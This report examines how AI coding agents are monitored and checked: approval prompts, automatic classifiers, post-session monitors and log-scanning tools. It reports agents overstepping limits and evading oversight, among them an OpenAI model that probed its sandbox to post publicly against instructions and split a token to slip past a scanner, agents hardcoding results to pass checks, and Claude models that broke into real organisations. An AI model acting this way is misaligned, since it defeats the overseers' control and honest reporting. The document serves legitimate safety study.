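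The rows with a person apply only when that person is at the desk. An agent that needs its first approval at eleven at night may wait until morning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

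A monitor can also read the log while the agent is still adding to it. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tested this on 34 tasks with logs from ordinary software systems. Models that kept reading while they reasoned found faults much sooner than models that alternated between reading and reasoning, with comparable accuracy. This kind of monitoring doesn't slow the agent down, but if the monitor runs 20 seconds behind, the agent in the example makes two more calls before anyone can stop it.

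### How long a real check takes

A two-second check is realistic for a small model. The guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds per step and the agent took 3.75 seconds, so checking every step made the agent take about 42% longer. A simpler classifier needed only 0.15 seconds, but it returned only "safe" or "unsafe", so a person who received an alarm would have had to work out the reason from the log.

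Larger models can take much longer. *StateMirror* (2026) measured typical times of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action for language models judging a coding agent's tool calls. At that speed, checking 200 calls would take 48 to 59 minutes, longer than the run. The judges also used 1,900 to 19,200 tokens per action, whether or not anything was wrong.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, recommends that a check take no longer than the tool call it examines. Fixed rules can meet this limit, for example by comparing a payment with a maximum or a recipient with a list. Using a second language model as the checker roughly doubles the delay at each step, and its verdicts are as unpredictable as the behaviour it is meant to control.

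*StateMirror*'s method inspects the agent's workspace and typically takes 1.5 milliseconds. But it checks only for tool calls that rely on something the agent made up. A command that sends real company data to the wrong place could pass, because everything it refers to exists.

Developers can get most of the speed of fixed rules and still use a model for the hard cases. In tests of *Agent-Sentry* (2026), fixed checks settled all but 3.1% of decisions, which a language model judged. This reduced the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. These runs contained only about two actions each, so the saving in longer runs would depend on how many actions the fixed checks could settle.

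### Do people read approval prompts?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits before starting work, so they look at some requests critically. Many users have turned off at least some of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start without any permission checks.

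*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 users, of whom only three said they read prompts carefully. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners, who described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry.

Approval prompts are part of the reason that users' checks fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that inadequate review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

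To test human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It then gave the same commands to auto mode, the automatic check it has since made the default for many users. Anthropic reports the totals and the cases in which the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

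| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would still have got through. The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands during a session, refusing about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

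These people were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product to support a decision about it. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits what practitioners report about themselves. If a person approving all 200 calls in the example became this inattentive, most of the ten hours would be wasted. People would probably click faster than that. At five seconds per prompt, the total delay falls to 17 minutes, but hardly anyone can assess an unfamiliar script in five seconds.

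### What developers replaced the prompts with

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the alternatives. Some products run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can act without asking. Anthropic reported that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but a sandbox protects only what its settings cover. Other products ask the user to approve a plan once. A third approach screens actions automatically and interrupts the user only for risky ones. In May 2026 the survey described this approach as an academic idea with no commercial use, although Anthropic's auto mode comes close to it.

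Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions have to wait:

1. Claude can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing. It can also do anything the user has specifically allowed, unless the permission is so broad that it would let almost any command through.
2. Claude can edit files in the project folder without a check, because the user can review the changes later.
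3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, another Claude model that has to decide before the action runs.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second reasons about the case before making the final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

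The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and the full system missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite its history.

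When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. A false alarm therefore usually causes only one retry, whereas an approval prompt could have stopped the work overnight. The limit matters because agents tend to look for another route when they are refused, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out.

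Anthropic doesn't show the classifier Claude's reasoning or tool results, partly so that Claude can't use them to argue for a wrong decision. The check therefore doesn't weaken as written reasoning becomes less informative, but it can't detect a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless.

Among sessions from ordinary use that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given Claude different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

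### OpenAI's review after the session

OpenAI checks its internal coding agents after they act, using a monitor that reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their end. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, and has flagged agents that encoded commands to disguise them or called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions.

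Carlucci and colleagues, who applied safety methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI company, point out that the monitor's verdict may arrive after the company has merged the agent's code into its shared software. In that case, the people who accept the code have to decide without the verdict.

A company could delay each merge until the monitor finishes. This would hold up each change by as much as half an hour but wouldn't slow the agent's own work, and it could keep bad code out of the shared software. It would not stop the agent from doing harm during the session, such as by uploading a file.

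High coverage of one kind of work can also hide gaps elsewhere. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that monitoring at Anthropic missed the work of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. Reading everything with the most capable monitors is very expensive, so developers often use cheaper ones widely and keep the best for riskier work. If they misjudge which work is risky, the best monitors won't read some of the logs that most need checking.

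### The model OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up. During limited internal use, it did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but the competition's rules asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the result publicly. The disclosure did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't reverse it by quickly withdrawing the submission, because other participants had already seen the method and used it in their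 own entries.

In another case, an automatic scanner blocked an action because it contained an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program rejoin them when it ran. The scanner missed this because it examined each action on its own, and the whole token never appeared in what it checked. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

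OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, wrote new tests based on the incidents and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. If the model appears to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The agent doesn't have to wait before every action, so most of the delay occurs in sessions that look suspicious.

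Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old safeguards, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. OpenAI gave no catch rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access. It said the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and it was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

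In August, OpenAI announced another multi-stage monitoring system. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, it runs at every token the model writes and escalates anything of concern. It could therefore raise a warning before the model has finished writing an action, which a review at the end of the session can't do.

### When the monitor is out of date

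A monitor can also become outdated when a company switches its agents to a new model. The agents' behaviour changes at once, but the monitor's rules and alarm thresholds still suit the old model. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this gap can open even if every part of the system works as designed. They also describe a slower decline, in which staff grant more and more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never found anything and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows.

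The researchers worked from public documents and didn't observe any of this at a company. OpenAI did have a similar problem with its long-horizon model, because controls designed around single actions didn't suit a model that could spend an hour looking for a way past them. A company could reduce the risk by restricting a new model until the monitor has been tested on that model's behaviour. This would delay the model's introduction once, instead of delaying every action it takes.

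### When a delay is worth having

Slowing an agent down helps only if the person or program doing the checking can recognise the problem and stop the action. Anthropic's testers could stop dangerous commands but mostly didn't notice them. OpenAI's scanner could block the token, but not when it was split into two halves. A longer wait wouldn't have helped in either case. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a CAISI report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists the best timing of checks and the right balance between automatic and human review among the questions experts haven't settled.

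Some checks can save time by ending a failed run early. In the example, checking every call lengthens a successful run by 400 seconds. If a run has gone hopelessly wrong by its 50th call and the monitor stops it there, the run takes 600 seconds instead of 2,000, a saving of 1,400. Checking therefore saves time overall if more than about 22% of runs fail in this way:

0.22 × 1,400 ≈ 0.78 × 400

The result depends heavily on how long each check takes. If a check took 15 seconds, four out of five runs would have to fail before checking saved any time. *StateMirror* makes the same point about single actions, where a check brings no net benefit if it sets the agent back about as much as the error it prevents. The calculation also assumes that the monitor recognises every failed run and never stops a good one. Wrongly stopping a run at the 50th call would waste ten minutes of useful work.

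## How can an AI system search logs too long for people to read?

Reviewers usually give an AI model one narrow question and have it read every log and cite the entries behind its answers. They then read a sample of the logs themselves to see how often the model was wrong. This works best for events that leave a clear trace in one place, and less well when the evidence is scattered across a long log or missing from it.

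*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an AI agent wrote a research paper, delegating parts of the work to sub-agents 79 times. Together the agents generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Dubois and colleagues recommend a seven-step procedure that draws on the practice of several groups that test AI models, including AISI, CAISI and METR. Their example is a search for refusals. The steps can also be used to check whether an agent claimed success after a tool call had failed, which is closer to the invented currency log.

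### Before anyone builds a scanner

The first step is to decide what the search is for, such as judging the agent's honesty or checking whether the test set-up works. For either purpose, reviewers need to know which tools the agent had, what limits applied and what its error messages looked like. If the test software cut off long error messages before the agent saw them, for example, an agent that claimed success may not have known about the failure. Reviewers who didn't know about the cut-off could mistake a software fault for dishonesty.

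In the second step, reviewers collect the logs in one database, convert them to one format and remove incomplete runs. Dubois and colleagues had 1,247 logs from four models after this step, and checked that every model had the same number of attempts at each test. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 runs crashed before the final message, and 6 of the other 60 contained a false claim of success. The rate of false claims is 10% among finished runs but 6% among all 100, so including the crashed runs would make the model look more honest.

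People then read some of the logs. Dubois and colleagues advise choosing logs of different lengths and scores, including suspicious ones such as successes that took very few steps. Their search for words like "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals, but reading the logs showed that models also refused in other words. An agent may also claim success in different ways, by writing "all tests pass", "ready to merge" or only a tick. A team that didn't read any logs would probably search only for the phrases it thought of.

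AI models can help at this stage by searching for things nobody has defined yet. Docent, Transluce's log-reading tool, accepts open-ended questions, such as whether the agent did anything irrelevant to its task. To group the results, a model writes a short description of each match, a large model proposes categories for these descriptions, and a smaller one assigns each description to a category (Meng, Huang and colleagues, *Introducing Docent*, 2025). For example, grouping false claims of success might show that most of them follow failed software installations.

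A search of this kind suggests ideas but doesn't measure anything. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that Docent's summaries often contained false positives. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* warns that a model asked to compare two logs is likely to report a difference even when there is no real one. It suggests having the model measure each log separately, then comparing the measurements.

The fourth step turns the general question into signs that different readers would recognise in the same places. For false claims of success, the reviewers have to settle several points:

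- whether an error counts if the agent later fixed it
- whether a search that found nothing is a failed call, since some search commands return an error code in that case
- whether "this should work now" is a claim of success

They might settle on this definition: the agent says in its final message that a step succeeded, although the last attempt at that step returned an error. Without a definition, the scanner may treat these cases differently from one log to the next.

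### Fixed patterns and questions to a model

The fifth step is to build the scanner. The simplest kind searches for exact text, such as "command not found". It takes almost no computing power and gives the same result every time, but it can't show whether an error mattered or whether the final message misrepresented it.

A model-based scanner can make that judgement. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI developed with the company Meridian Labs, offers both kinds of scanner. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the standard prompt contains the log with numbered messages, followed by the question. The model has to explain its assessment, cite message numbers and finish with an answer in a fixed form. For a false claim of success, it might write that the test command failed in message 42 and that the agent never ran it again but claimed in message 57 that all tests pass.

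Pattern searches and AI models work well together. A pattern search can pick out the logs that contain an error code, and the model then reads only those. But the model misses any failure that has no recognisable error code.

Dubois and colleagues recommend telling the model that its job is to grade the log, because scanners sometimes carry on with the agent's task instead. They also suggest giving examples of what does and doesn't count, adding an "other" category for unexpected cases, and trying the scanner on about ten logs before running it on more. A team that skipped this step and asked a chatbot about each log in turn would have only impressions, because it would have no fixed rule to test.

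Scanners sometimes report something that isn't in the log. Requiring scanners to cite messages makes this less common and lets a person check an alarm by reading two messages instead of 800. Citations are much less useful when the scanner finds nothing, because no single message proves that an event never happened.

The scanner's answers also depend on which messages it receives. By default, Scout leaves out system messages, which contain the operator's standing instructions to the agent. If those instructions say that a certain error is harmless, the scanner might still raise a false alarm about it.

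### When the log doesn't fit

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* explains that when a conversation is too long, Scout splits it into pieces that each fill at most 80% of the available window. The model answers the same question about each piece separately, and Scout merges the answers using a rule that depends on their type. Users can change the rule, and the defaults can mislead someone who doesn't know them.

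| Type of answer | Default rule | Possible result for a log in three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes if any piece gives yes | A failure in the first piece and a false claim in the third give "no" |
| Number | Average of the pieces | Counts of 6, 0 and 0 failed calls give 2 |
| Form with several fields | Last piece only | Findings from the first two pieces disappear |

The problem in the first row is the main one when the question is about false success. The failed call and the claim of success are in different pieces of the log, so the model may find nothing wrong in either piece. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general difficulty in finding errors, because the evidence about one step may be scattered over distant parts of a run.

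Splitting can also produce more false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 40% of harmless logs that have ten pieces (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Reviewers can reduce the problem by scanning twice. The first scan lists every failed call and notes whether the agent tried again. The second reads this list together with the final message. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes message numbering that continues from one piece of the log to the next, so reviewers can trace each item on the list to the original message. But the second scan can't recover a failure that the first one missed.

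Transluce recommends summarising each long log and grouping the summaries instead of the logs. This carries the same risk, because a summariser that trusts the agent's final message may repeat the false claim that the reviewers are looking for. Summaries also lengthen the trail of evidence. In Docent, each step can cite only the items it received, so a conclusion drawn from summaries cites the summaries, and a reader has to go from there to the log.

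Evidence is also split between the conversations of the main agent and its sub-agents. Scout can scan each conversation separately, but it doesn't merge the results. If a sub-agent's test failed and the main agent reported success, the failure and the claim may be in different conversations. In the 13-million-token run, 89% of the tokens came from delegated work. The Transect software, which Pilditch and colleagues built on top of Scout, shows reviewers recorded events, sub-agents and the scanner's labels on one timeline.

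Even a log that fits in the context window can be hard for a model to judge. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six advanced models to find the first mistake in agents' runs, where people had already marked the mistakes. The best result was 27% on software repair and 32% on computer tasks, although these runs averaged only about 30 steps. Accuracy was lower in longer runs. Finding the first mistake is harder than noticing an error code, because the model has to judge every step up to that point. Newer models are also now available. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a model has understood a log just because it has read all of it.

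### Testing the scanner against human readers

The sixth step is validation. People label a sample of logs without seeing the scanner's answers, then compare their labels with the scanner's. One careful reader may be enough for something as definite as an error code. For judgements such as whether a message is misleading, Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers, because readers will often disagree.

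In this invented example, the reviewers read 400 logs and find 20 false claims of success. They study the cases the scanner got wrong, revise its prompt and test it again. Then they label a fresh sample of 400 logs, which also contains 20 false claims.

| Test | False claims caught | Harmless logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, first sample | 13 of 20 (65%) | 19 of 380 (5%) |
| Revised prompt, first sample | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11 of 380 (3%) |
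| Revised prompt, fresh sample | 16 of 20 (80%) | 15 of 380 (4%) |

Without validation, the team would have reported false claims in 8% of logs, based on the first prompt's 32 alarms. The real share was 5%, and most of the alarms were wrong. Without the fresh sample, the team would have believed that the revised scanner caught 95% of false claims. That figure is too high because the reviewers wrote the new prompt to fix the first prompt's mistakes on the original sample.

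The 80% is also uncertain, because it depends on only 20 cases. If the scanner caught a share *p* of *n* known cases, an approximate 95% range for its true rate (the Wilson interval) is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96

If a scanner catches 16 of 20 known cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is 58% to 92%. If 250 of 5,000 logs contain a false claim, the scanner might miss about 20 to 105 of them. Even a perfect score would leave room for doubt, since a scanner with a true catch rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of catching all 20. Catching 160 of 200 known cases would narrow the interval to 74% to 85%, but if 5% of logs contain a false claim, people would have to read about 4,000 logs to find 200 cases.

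Reviewers can find rare cases faster by concentrating on logs that the scanner has flagged, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose a scanner flags 250 of 5,000 logs. People read 100 of these and find 32 false claims, then read 300 of the unflagged logs and find 2. Each flagged log they read represents 2.5 logs in the full set, and each unflagged one represents almost 16, so the scanner caught about 80 false claims and missed about 32, a rate of 71%. Without weighting, the rate would appear to be 94% (32 of 34). Reviewers need to read some unflagged logs because the flagged ones give no evidence about what the scanner missed.

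Dubois and colleagues validated their refusal scanner on 400 samples and report a nearly perfect F1 score of 0.998. But they chose a relatively objective event, so the result may not carry over to subtler behaviour. One researcher supplied the labels, and when the team then widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, they tested the new version on the same validation set. They list the right sample size as an open question.

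Scout can automatically compare a scanner's answers with human labels and show the percentage that match. This percentage can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. In the example above, a scanner that answered "no" to every log would match the human labels 95% of the time. Meridian Labs' *Validation* describes a validation set as a "rough heuristic" for seeing how changes to a prompt affect the results.

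### Different answers from the same scanner

A model may answer differently when it reads the same log again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), one model gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61% of cases on a test of judging chatbot answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 mostly newer models and found that single verdicts matched the majority verdict about 96% to 99% of the time on the same test. It also found that swapping the order of the two answers being compared changed between 4% and 19% of the verdicts. The two papers measure agreement differently, and neither tested long logs.

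Some of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, combines many separate ratings into each verdict, which is another source of instability because one changed rating can reverse the result.

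Reviewers can run a scanner three times and take the majority answer. If the scanner has an 80% chance of catching each false claim, and the runs are independent, this raises the rate to about 90%. But if it catches the same 16 of 20 false claims every time, the rate stays at 80%. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that models gave consistent scores that were wrong in a direction specific to each model, and repeating the scoring only made the wrong score more precise.

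Using several models can reveal mistakes peculiar to one of them. Transect supports both this and repeated runs, but Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement doesn't prove an answer correct. They also note that many of an analyst's reasonable-looking choices can change the findings, including the model, the definitions and the size of the pieces. They therefore recommend keeping the scanner's original answers and settings, since running it again may produce different labels.

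### Using the results

In the seventh step, reviewers either act on individual findings, for example by repairing a broken test, or use the results to compare models. A comparison has to allow for the scanner's errors. If *q* is the share of logs flagged, *TPR* the true positive rate and *FPR* the false positive rate, the estimated share of bad logs is

( *q* − *FPR* ) / ( *TPR* − *FPR* )

Suppose the revised scanner, which flags 80% of logs with false claims and 4% of logs without them, flags 12% of one model's logs and 8% of another's. After correcting for the scanner's errors, about 10.5% of the first model's logs and 5.3% of the second's contain false claims. The first model therefore makes false claims twice as often, although its logs were flagged only one and a half times as often. This correction assumes that the scanner works equally well on both models. If one of them phrases its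 claims unusually, the reviewers need a separate validation sample for it.

A team that skipped this step might show a few striking logs and let readers assume they were typical. Dubois and colleagues advise using individual examples only as illustrations and basing conclusions on the whole set.

### Inspect Scout and Docent

Scout and Docent overlap considerably, but they suit different tasks. Scout works well for asking the same question of each new batch of logs. METR's *Running Scout Scans* describes a system that runs scanners for reward hacking, sandbagging and broken test environments in this way. Docent is more convenient for investigations where each answer leads to a new question.

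| | Inspect Scout | Docent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the analysis | A researcher, usually as a few lines of code | A coding agent, from a request in ordinary language |
| What the tool runs | Scanners, on up to 25 logs at once by default | A plan of database queries and model readings |
| How it handles long logs | Splits them and merges the answers | Recommends sampling or summarising them first |
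| How people check it | Message citations and labelled samples | Citations, human labels and a readable plan |

Transluce introduced Docent's plans in June 2026 (*Introducing Analysis Plans*, 2026). A plan first runs a database query that returns a table of the selected material, such as all failed runs of one model. Each row becomes one call to a model. A further query can gather all the answers into a single row, so that another model can read them together and group them. If the user changes a later step, Docent reuses the stored results of the unchanged steps. Another person can open the plan to see which logs went into a conclusion.

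Meng and colleagues also built a way to test explanations by rerunning the agent. Docent saved snapshots of the agent's virtual machine during a run, so a user could return to an earlier point, change a message and let the agent continue. Snapshots are necessary because a log records what the agent read and wrote but not the state of its files.

The researchers used this method on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents assist with harmful tasks. In one run, an error message included the folder name "harmful_tools", and Claude then refused to plagiarise a short story. The log showed only that the refusal came after the message. When the researchers changed the folder name to "tools" and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused, which suggests that the original name had revealed to Claude that it was being tested.

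Rerunning an agent once with changed text gives only weak evidence of what caused its behavior, because a model can behave differently on each attempt even with the same text. Suppose reviewers suspect that an agent falsely claimed success because it had forgotten an early failure. They could resume the run 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the error message repeated just before the end. If the agent falsely claimed success in 14 of the unchanged runs and 3 of the runs with the reminder, forgetting would be a plausible cause, although the reminder might also have made the agent more cautious.

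### What a search costs

The computing cost of scanning logs with a model is roughly the product of the number of logs, their average length in tokens, the price per token, the number of questions and the number of repeats. At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, one pass over 5,000 logs of 300,000 tokens each costs $3,000. Asking five questions separately, three times each, raises this to $45,000. If only 30% of the logs contain an error code, selecting those logs with a pattern search first would reduce the cost of asking one question once from $3,000 to $900.

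Reviewers could also ask all five questions in one reading, but Dubois and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how this affects accuracy. A cheaper model is another option. An example in Transluce's documentation uses a small model to summarise each log and a larger one to group the summaries. Reviewers need to repeat the validation whenever they change models, because models can respond differently to the same prompt.

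Validating the scan can cost more than running it. If a person reads only the failed calls and the final message, and so needs 15 minutes per log, labelling two samples of 400 logs still takes 200 hours.

### What the log leaves out

A scanner can find only what someone recorded. Dubois and colleagues note that access to a model's reasoning depends on the model and the set-up. Some providers give customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. In that case, a reviewer may see that a test failed and that the agent claimed success, but not whether the agent had noticed the failure. A scanner that counts only deliberate false claims would find fewer in that provider's logs than in logs with the full reasoning, even if the models behaved identically.

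The log may also lack tool output that the harness cut, sub-agents' work that another system stored, or the effects of a program that kept running after the agent finished. Transluce warns that models are more likely to invent an answer when the logs don't contain one, so a scanner for false success should be able to return "cannot tell". Reviewers should report logs with that result separately instead of counting them as harmless.

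## What have log reviews found that scores and alarms missed?

Log reviews have shown that some tests badly understated what AI agents can do, that some correct answers came from shortcuts, and that agents had broken into real organisations months before anyone noticed. A log can prove that an agent did something and often suggests why, but it can't show how many similar cases the reviewers overlooked.

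### Failures that had little to do with ability

When an agent fails a test, the score doesn't show whether it lacked the skill, refused the task or had a broken tool. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 logs from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles. One model refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Several gave up easily on difficult puzzles, and in about 30% of their messages they claimed in some form that the puzzle couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two models made the required tool calls in fewer than half of their messages.

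These counts suggest that the scores were too low for some models, but they don't show how many more puzzles the agents would have solved if they had kept trying. Finding that out would require fixing the problem and running the test again.

Transluce used its log-reading tool, Docent, to review logs from InterCode, a test that researchers often use to assess the cyber risks of AI. Docent found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was trying to use software packages that were missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised the share of tasks GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%, so the missing software accounted for about three in ten of the original failures. The logs also showed that GPT-4o began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after getting stuck repeatedly on one task, which would have looked like any other failure in the scores.

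Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. It has to follow a policy document and change bookings in a database while another model plays the customer. Researchers usually report a measure of reliability, here the chance that an agent succeeds five times out of five:

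pass^5 = (1/*T*) × sum over all tasks of *C*(*c_i*, 5) / *C*(*n_i*, 5)

*T* is the number of tasks, *n_i* the number of attempts at task *i*, *c_i* the number that succeeded, and *C*(*n*, 5) the number of ways to choose five items from *n*. The measure is strict, so an agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task scores only 126/252, or 0.5, on it.

Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, particularly those on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They used what they found to write instructions for two AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read each agent's instructions, log and answer alongside the official answer, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50:

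- In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy.
- In eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

Leaving out these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents reliably solved about ten tasks in both cases (20.8% of 50 and 40% of 25). The average doubled because they had scored almost nothing on the flawed tasks. A company that relied on the original figure would have thought the agents about half as reliable as they were on fairly marked tasks.

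The search started from tasks that agents failed, so it was less likely to catch errors that let an agent pass undeservedly. Many of the errors it found have independent support, because another team had reported them in 2025 and Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their analysis.

### Correct answers from shortcuts

Scores can also be too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of agents based on nine models, across nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs. The researchers used Docent to search 1,634 logs from three of the tests for six kinds of event, including shortcuts, broken instructions and failed tool calls.

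In eight cases, agents working on AssistantBench, a test of web research, found the official answers online instead of working them out. Such cases were rare among the logs, but these successes are little evidence of how useful the agent would be, because a customer's question has no official answer to look up. On two science tests, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs so that the automatic checks would pass.

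Log review found a larger problem in τ-Bench Airline. The test's official code included a ready-made agent whose instructions contained examples of solved tasks, and some of these came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after they had paid for their runs, and they discarded all of that agent's results. Scores alone would not have revealed the leak, because an answer the agent was given counts the same as one it worked out.

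Two agents with the same score can also differ greatly in the harm they might do. A web agent that leaks a customer's credit card number and one that declines to answer both score zero. In the logs, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks where the customer pressed for something against policy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

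Logs are weaker evidence of why agents succeed. On the three tests that Kapoor and colleagues searched, agents that checked their own work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. The checking may have helped, or answers may be easier to check on easier tasks. The InterCode result is better evidence of a cause because Transluce changed the test environment and measured again. The researchers manually checked only a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged, so it is unclear how many shortcuts Docent missed.

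Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not carry over. They are answering the objection that an agent clever enough to find a shortcut has shown ability. They accept that AI models also make mistakes when reading logs, but argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a thousand-step task. That is plausible for spotting an answer copied from a website, but less convincing for subtle errors, which advanced models were poor at locating in tests by Rahman and colleagues.

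### Breaches nobody had noticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on the search.

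Anthropic began its log review on 23 July, found suspicious logs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By the time Anthropic published its findings, it had managed to reach two of these organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

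The six runs make up about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 logs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Six is a minimum. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many cases the search missed, and a run in which Claude behaved badly without reaching the internet would not have counted.

In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. When Claude came across real systems, it usually assumed they were part of the exercise.

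The logs show that three models responded differently to evidence that a target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
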